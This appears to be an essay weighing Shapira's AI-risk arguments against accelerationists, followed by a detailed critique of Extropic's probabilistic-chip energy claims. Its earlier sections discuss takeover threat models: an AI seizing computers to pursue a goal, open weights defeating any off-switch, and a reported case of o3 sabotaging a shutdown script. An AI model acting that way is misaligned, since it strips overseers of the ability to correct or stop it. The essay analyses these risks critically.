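Shapira told Jaffee that he would stop expecting doom for a couple of decades if AI needed data centres a thousand times larger, or ideally a million times. That timescale is consistent with capacity doubling every year, which would produce a thousandfold increase in ten years and a millionfold increase in twenty. But he suspected that a better algorithm might make one existing data centre enough. Nobody could rule this out in 2023, and it is still hard to rule out because it depends on a method that nobody has found.

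A later chapter of the X Space covers "Real-World Latency and API Rate Limits", the delays a program faces when it depends on other systems. Such delays can greatly limit the benefit of faster thinking. If a fifth of a research project is spent waiting for physical experiments, doing all the thinking instantly makes the project only five times as fast. An AI might avoid some of this waiting by choosing better experiments or running more at once. The chapter in which Bayeslord arrives is titled "Why Speed Doesn't Matter", which suggests that he thought the issue overrated.

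Physical limits are a good argument against a takeover in an afternoon, but a weaker one against the slower disasters that now make up most of Shapira's estimate, because a machine could still cause a disaster even if it needed five years to do so.

### Why an AI would harm anyone

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a "category error". He argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, and that machines have no such history. Shapira attacked Andreessen's position in threads on X that year.

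In the script example, the AI seizes other people's computers because the user asked for money and more computers bring in more money. It doesn't have to hate anyone or fear death to do this. Shapira compared it to a kind man who tramples ants on his way to do a good deed because it never occurs to him that they matter.

Andreessen's argument also fits badly with e/acc's own view of capitalism as a kind of intelligence. Markets aren't alive and didn't evolve a survival instinct, yet Verdon thinks they reliably push the world in a direction. If a market can do that, so can a computer program. Andreessen is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring greed and fear, but this rules out only one way an AI could become dangerous.

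The X Space also had a chapter called "Galactic Resources vs. Human Extermination". The title brings to mind a common objection, that a machine with a whole galaxy available would have little need to take the Earth from us. The objection has some merit, because the Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth. A civilisation that had moved from Type I to Type II on Verdon's scale could therefore leave us our sunlight and give up almost none of its energy. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might well do so.

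The abundance of resources in the galaxy is reassuring only about an AI that has already left Earth. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so an AI would have to build its first factories and power stations on or near the Earth. It would have the most reason to act against people at that stage, because it would be at its weakest and they could still interfere with it.

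### Whether people could switch it off

The best short answer to Shapira is probably that AI runs on chips in buildings with an outside power supply, so somebody could cut the power. This answer works well for a single model in one company's data centre.

In the March Space, the accelerationists were working against human control of AI. Someone had just put the weights of Meta's LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model) on BitTorrent, where anyone could copy them. According to diyhpl.us, Masad was delighted that AI is "inherently uncontrollable". Verdon predicted that open models would keep changing until the authorities had to stop trying to control them. He also wanted new kinds of chips and new sources of energy, so that nobody could stop AI by restricting one point in its supply chain.

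They were worried about governments and large companies, and someone who fears tyranny has good reason to want tools that no tyrant can confiscate. But if no government can withdraw a model, nobody else can switch it off either, so Verdon's programme would remove the safeguard that his side's best short answer depends on.

Another chapter of the X Space concerns a "10-Megabyte AI Virus". A program that small could hardly contain a powerful AI of the present kind. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 13,000 times as much. But a ten-megabyte program could fetch a powerful AI from elsewhere or use one over the internet, and LLaMA's size did not stop people from copying it.

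Bayeslord argued for spreading models anyway, because if companies keep their best AI private, whoever steals or rebuilds it gains a huge advantage over everyone else. If everyone's tools improve together, the argument goes, society adapts and attackers have less to exploit. This is persuasive when the threat is criminals with slightly better software. But Shapira told Jaffee, in response to a similar proposal by Buterin, that an AI able to defend people against any threat must be a general problem-solver, and so raises the same alignment problem as the AI it defends against.

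People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can switch the AI off. Jaffee suggested that checking a plan is easier than making one. Shapira agreed for problems such as protein folding, but doubted that it held for a hundred lines of complicated code that would change the world once somebody ran it. People could refuse to run anything they didn't understand, but they would lose much of the AI's usefulness, and a competitor might run it anyway.

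Verdon might not want people to control AI's off switch too tightly. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI models should have freedom of speech, and that they would eventually "make good points about how to steer systems in our civilization". Although listening to good advice is sensible, a society that came to depend on an AI's advice might find switching it off too disruptive long before the AI resisted.

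In May 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. This favours Shapira's view, because nobody had given the model any goal beyond solving the problems. But when told to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in only 7 of 100 test runs, and rewriting a script doesn't show that a model could stop people from cutting its power.

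## Shapira's criticism of Extropic's hardware claims

Extropic, Verdon's chip company, bet early that a shortage of electricity would hold back AI. The company promised in *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One*, a post published on 29 October 2025, that once its new kind of computer succeeds, "energy constraints will no longer limit AI scaling". Shapira posted his critical thread on X the same day.

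### How the chip draws samples

Extropic calls its chip a thermodynamic sampling unit, or TSU. A TSU takes numbers that describe a probability distribution and outputs random samples from it. Its basic part is a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, a circuit whose voltage fluctuates randomly between two levels that represent +1 and −1. A control voltage sets how much time the p-bit spends at each level. In a TSU, this voltage depends on the states of neighbouring p-bits.

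Extropic's *TSU 101 An Entirely New Type of Computing Hardware* (2025) explains this with just two bits, x₀ and x₁. Each combination of the two has an "energy":

E = −(b₀x₀ + b₁x₁ + w·x₀x₁)

b₀ and b₁ push each bit towards +1, and w pushes the bits to agree. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E), so combinations with lower energy are more likely. If b₀ and b₁ are zero and w is 0.5, the energy is −0.5 when the bits match and +0.5 when they differ, which gives weights of about 1.65 and 0.61. The weights of all four combinations add up to 4.51, so each matching pair has a probability of 36.6% and each mismatched pair 13.4%.

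The chip reaches the same probabilities by Gibbs sampling, without adding anything up. It updates one bit at a time, based only on the values of that bit's neighbours. Here, a bit whose neighbour is +1 becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2w)), or 73.1%, and a bit whose neighbour is −1 becomes +1 with probability 26.9%. If the left bit starts at +1 and the right bit at −1, the left bit will probably switch to −1 when it updates. The right bit will then probably stay at −1. Over many rounds, the pair spends about 36.6% of the time in each matching state.

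For two bits, adding up the weights of all the states would be easier than Gibbs sampling. But Extropic's simulations used grids of 4,900 bits, which have 2^4,900 possible states, a number with 1,476 digits. No computer could add up that many weights, but Gibbs sampling still needs only the values of a bit's neighbours to update it.

### From samples to pictures

To make pictures this way, a company has to choose the connections between p-bits so that realistic images have low energy. Doing this in one step works badly because there are many photographs of dogs and many of aeroplanes but hardly any of things halfway between. A sampler that starts at a dog and changes a few bits at a time therefore rarely reaches an aeroplane.

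Extropic's answer borrows from diffusion models, the kind of AI behind many image generators. In training, the company adds noise to real pictures in stages until only noise is left, and trains a separate model to undo each stage. To make a new picture, the chip starts with random pixels. The first model samples a slightly cleaner image and passes it to the next. Each model's output has to stay close to the image it received, so the model rarely has to move from an image of a dog to one of an aeroplane.

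In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) tried this on a black-and-white version of Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of tiny pictures of clothes. They chained up to eight models, each using a 70-by-70 grid of p-bits. In each grid, 834 p-bits held the data and the rest helped to capture patterns in it.

### Where the 10,000-fold figure comes from

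Extropic said its models could be about 10,000 times more energy efficient than "standard image generation algorithms on GPUs", the graphics chips that run most AI. At the time, no TSU had made a picture, and Extropic's pictures came from a simulation running on GPUs. Jelinčič and colleagues had built and measured the p-bit circuit, which produced about ten million random bits a second at roughly 350 attojoules each (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). They used physical models to estimate the energy for the wiring, the clock and the circuit that combines the neighbours' signals. That brought the total to around 2,000 attojoules per update, less than a fifth of which they had measured.

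The paper's figures allow a rough check. Each denoising step uses an estimated 1.6 nanojoules, so eight steps use about 13. The baselines were small versions of three common types of image generator, running on Nvidia's A100 GPU. The team measured one of them, a variational autoencoder whose pictures scored about as well as Extropic's, at about 150,000 nanojoules per picture, almost 12,000 times as much as the eight steps. If you use the team's theoretical estimate for the GPU instead, the ratio is about 3,000.

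Jelinčič and colleagues say their model "almost certainly underestimates" the energy a complete device would use, though they usually find its estimates within a factor of ten of those from a detailed design. A tenfold underestimate would still leave a gain of about 1,000-fold. Comparing the device with the ordinary diffusion model they tested would have produced a larger gain, because that model used far more energy than the autoencoder. So the 10,000-fold figure is a reasonable estimate for this task.

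The task is tiny, however, and the advantage shrank when the same team tried a harder one. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they needed an ordinary neural network to translate the p-bits' output into pictures. They estimated that the combined system would use about a tenth of the energy of a conventional one. That tenfold saving would still be valuable, but it is a thousand times smaller than the headline figure.

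### What Shapira credited and what he disputed

Shapira credited Extropic with building working hardware and explaining what it did. A commenter on vyrotek's Hacker News post, *Extropic is building thermodynamic computing hardware*, was more critical, complaining that the company had hyped its launch and then made no effort to make it understandable.

Shapira made four complaints:

- Most useful AI computation does not fit the chip's inputs and outputs.
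- The simulation library could have come before more than $30 million of hardware.
- The energy comparison was underspecified.
- What Extropic used to call a "thermodynamic computer" had become a "probabilistic computer".

Neither Extropic nor Verdon seems to have replied to him directly, but the company's publications bear on all four.

Shapira was partly right about the comparison. Extropic's posts said that the figure came from simulations on small benchmarks, but a reader who sees "standard image generation algorithms" will probably think of products that turn text into detailed pictures, not a small autoencoder that generates black-and-white images of shoes. The paper identifies the baselines, at least in its December 2025 version. Extropic also released the code and paid an independent researcher to replicate the results. Anyone with a GPU can therefore check the simulations, but not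 the energy use of a chip that didn't yet exist.

The complaint about the name is the weakest. Extropic used both words at the launch, and its home page, *Thermodynamic Computing*, still used both in August 2026. Researchers had used "thermodynamic computing" as a broad term for machines like this since at least 2019. A better version of the complaint is that physics plays a smaller role than the name suggests. Some designs settle into the right distribution by themselves, while in Extropic's, transistor noise supplies the random bits and a clock and a decades-old algorithm organise them into useful samples.

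The complaint about the order of spending is typical of a start-up investor, who would want to know whether anyone needs a product before paying to build it. The library, thrml, runs on ordinary GPUs, and simulation produced all the pictures in the paper, so outside researchers could have begun looking for useful algorithms years earlier. But simulation could not have shown that the manufactured p-bit circuit worked or how much energy it used, and the 10,000-fold claim depends on both. Extropic may also have run simulations privately long before it released the library.

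When Extropic launched a programming framework called Torx in the summer of 2026, it acknowledged a related problem, summing up the response to its previous launch as "Cool alien computer, but how am I supposed to program this thing?" (Extropic, 2026). This suggests that the software had lagged behind the hardware, though it doesn't show that the hardware was premature.

### Whether the chip suits useful AI

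Shapira's most important complaint was about inputs and outputs. A language model does a huge number of multiplications to calculate how likely each possible next word is, and then draws one sample, so a chip that eliminated the work of sampling would save almost no computation.

Extropic anticipated this objection. It granted that today's algorithms "do as little sampling as possible", but said this was because researchers had spent a decade designing them for GPUs, which are bad at sampling. It expected better algorithms to evolve once people had TSUs to run them on. This plausibly explains the mismatch, and GPUs themselves began as hardware for video games. But customers would have to buy the chip before the algorithms that would justify it exist. Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware* makes much the same complaint about probabilistic bits, that users would have to train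 new models. Normal Computing competes with Extropic, so it has an incentive to criticize this approach.

Kerem Çamsarı, who helped establish the p-bit and co-founded another company that sells p-bit hardware, was cautious too. He said in UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* that the real question was whether such a machine could beat conventional ones in cost and speed "on the tasks it suits", which leaves open how many such tasks there are.

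Extropic offered a more direct answer in September 2026 with *Z1T*, which describes a small language model for its next chip, the Z1. *Z1T* concedes that transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, are the dominant kind of AI. The Z1 has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others. In Z1T, the chip averages many samples from a p-bit to get an ordinary number, which lets it do a simple version of the multiplications in a neural network. A conventional reprogrammable chip does the rest of the computation.

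The company estimated that this system would use about 0.29 microjoules per token, or piece of text, compared with 40.9 for Nvidia's H100 GPU running at 10% of its peak speed, a 139-fold gain in energy efficiency. At peak speed, the GPU would need 4.09 microjoules per token, and the gain would be 14-fold.

These figures leave out the last step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Extropic's own figure for its system with that step included is about 136 microjoules per token. The GPU also has to do the last step, but at 10% of peak speed it could use another 95 microjoules on it before its total exceeded that of Extropic's system. A GPU could also do the last step in Extropic's system, but the step would then use the same energy in both systems, and Extropic's advantage would still be much smaller than 139-fold.

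The comparison also favours Extropic because the GPU estimate counts multiplications by zero. In the layers designed for the Z1, each output depends on only four of hundreds of inputs, but the estimate counts multiplications for all of them. Extropic's own experiments suggested that densely connected models make better use of each operation, so someone designing for a GPU could probably match Z1T with a smaller model.

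Z1T shows that a TSU can be used in something like ordinary language modelling, which is more than Shapira might have expected. But the p-bits would account for only 3% of the 0.29 microjoules, and for less than 0.01% of the total once the last step is included. Nearly all the energy would go on work the chip can't do. His complaint has held up well so far, although Extropic hopes to move more of that work onto later chips.

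### What Extropic had delivered by late 2026

Extropic had made real hardware, but not yet a TSU that customers could use for serious AI. The company dates X0, one of its early test chips, to early 2025. Its *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) describes a development board that connects X0 to a conventional processor. Some early partners had tried the board before the launch. The paper behind the 10,000-fold claim appeared in the journal *npj Unconventional Computing* in 2026. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* reported the figure as an estimate for a simple image-generation benchmark.

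In July 2026, Extropic signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. Extropic (2026) said the letter was non-binding and the money would help bring the first Z1 clusters online and demonstrate the chip on generative AI. That demonstration would settle much of the argument, but it had not happened when the government signed. According to Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware*, early access to a Z1 card for servers will begin in 2027.

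### The chip and Verdon's record

Extropic is a fair test of Verdon's judgement about technology, because he chose the problem and has staked his career on the solution. He was right that energy would become a serious constraint on AI, but so far he has been less successful in choosing the hardware. When Quantum Zeitgeist published *Extropic Unveils AI Chip Harnessing Natural Fluctuations*, the company planned to use superconducting aluminium, with room-temperature semiconductors as a second line of work. It has since switched to ordinary transistors. The switch was sensible, since existing factories can make the new chips, but it means his early confidence was partly misplaced. His biggest forecast, that TSUs will take over much of AI, is still untested.

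If the Z1 fails, people should give somewhat less weight to Verdon's other predictions about how quickly technology will advance, though plenty of good physicists have started companies that failed. The failure wouldn't show that AI is dangerous, because whether a superintelligence would escape human control doesn't depend on how much energy a p-bit uses. A successful chip would show that engineers can put transistor noise to good use, but it wouldn't support Verdon's view that thermodynamics favours a growing civilisation.

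A very successful chip might even strengthen Shapira's case, since he accepts that a need for vastly larger data centres would delay doom. Hardware that made advanced AI a thousand times more efficient would remove much of that need and make it easier to run such an AI where nobody was watching.
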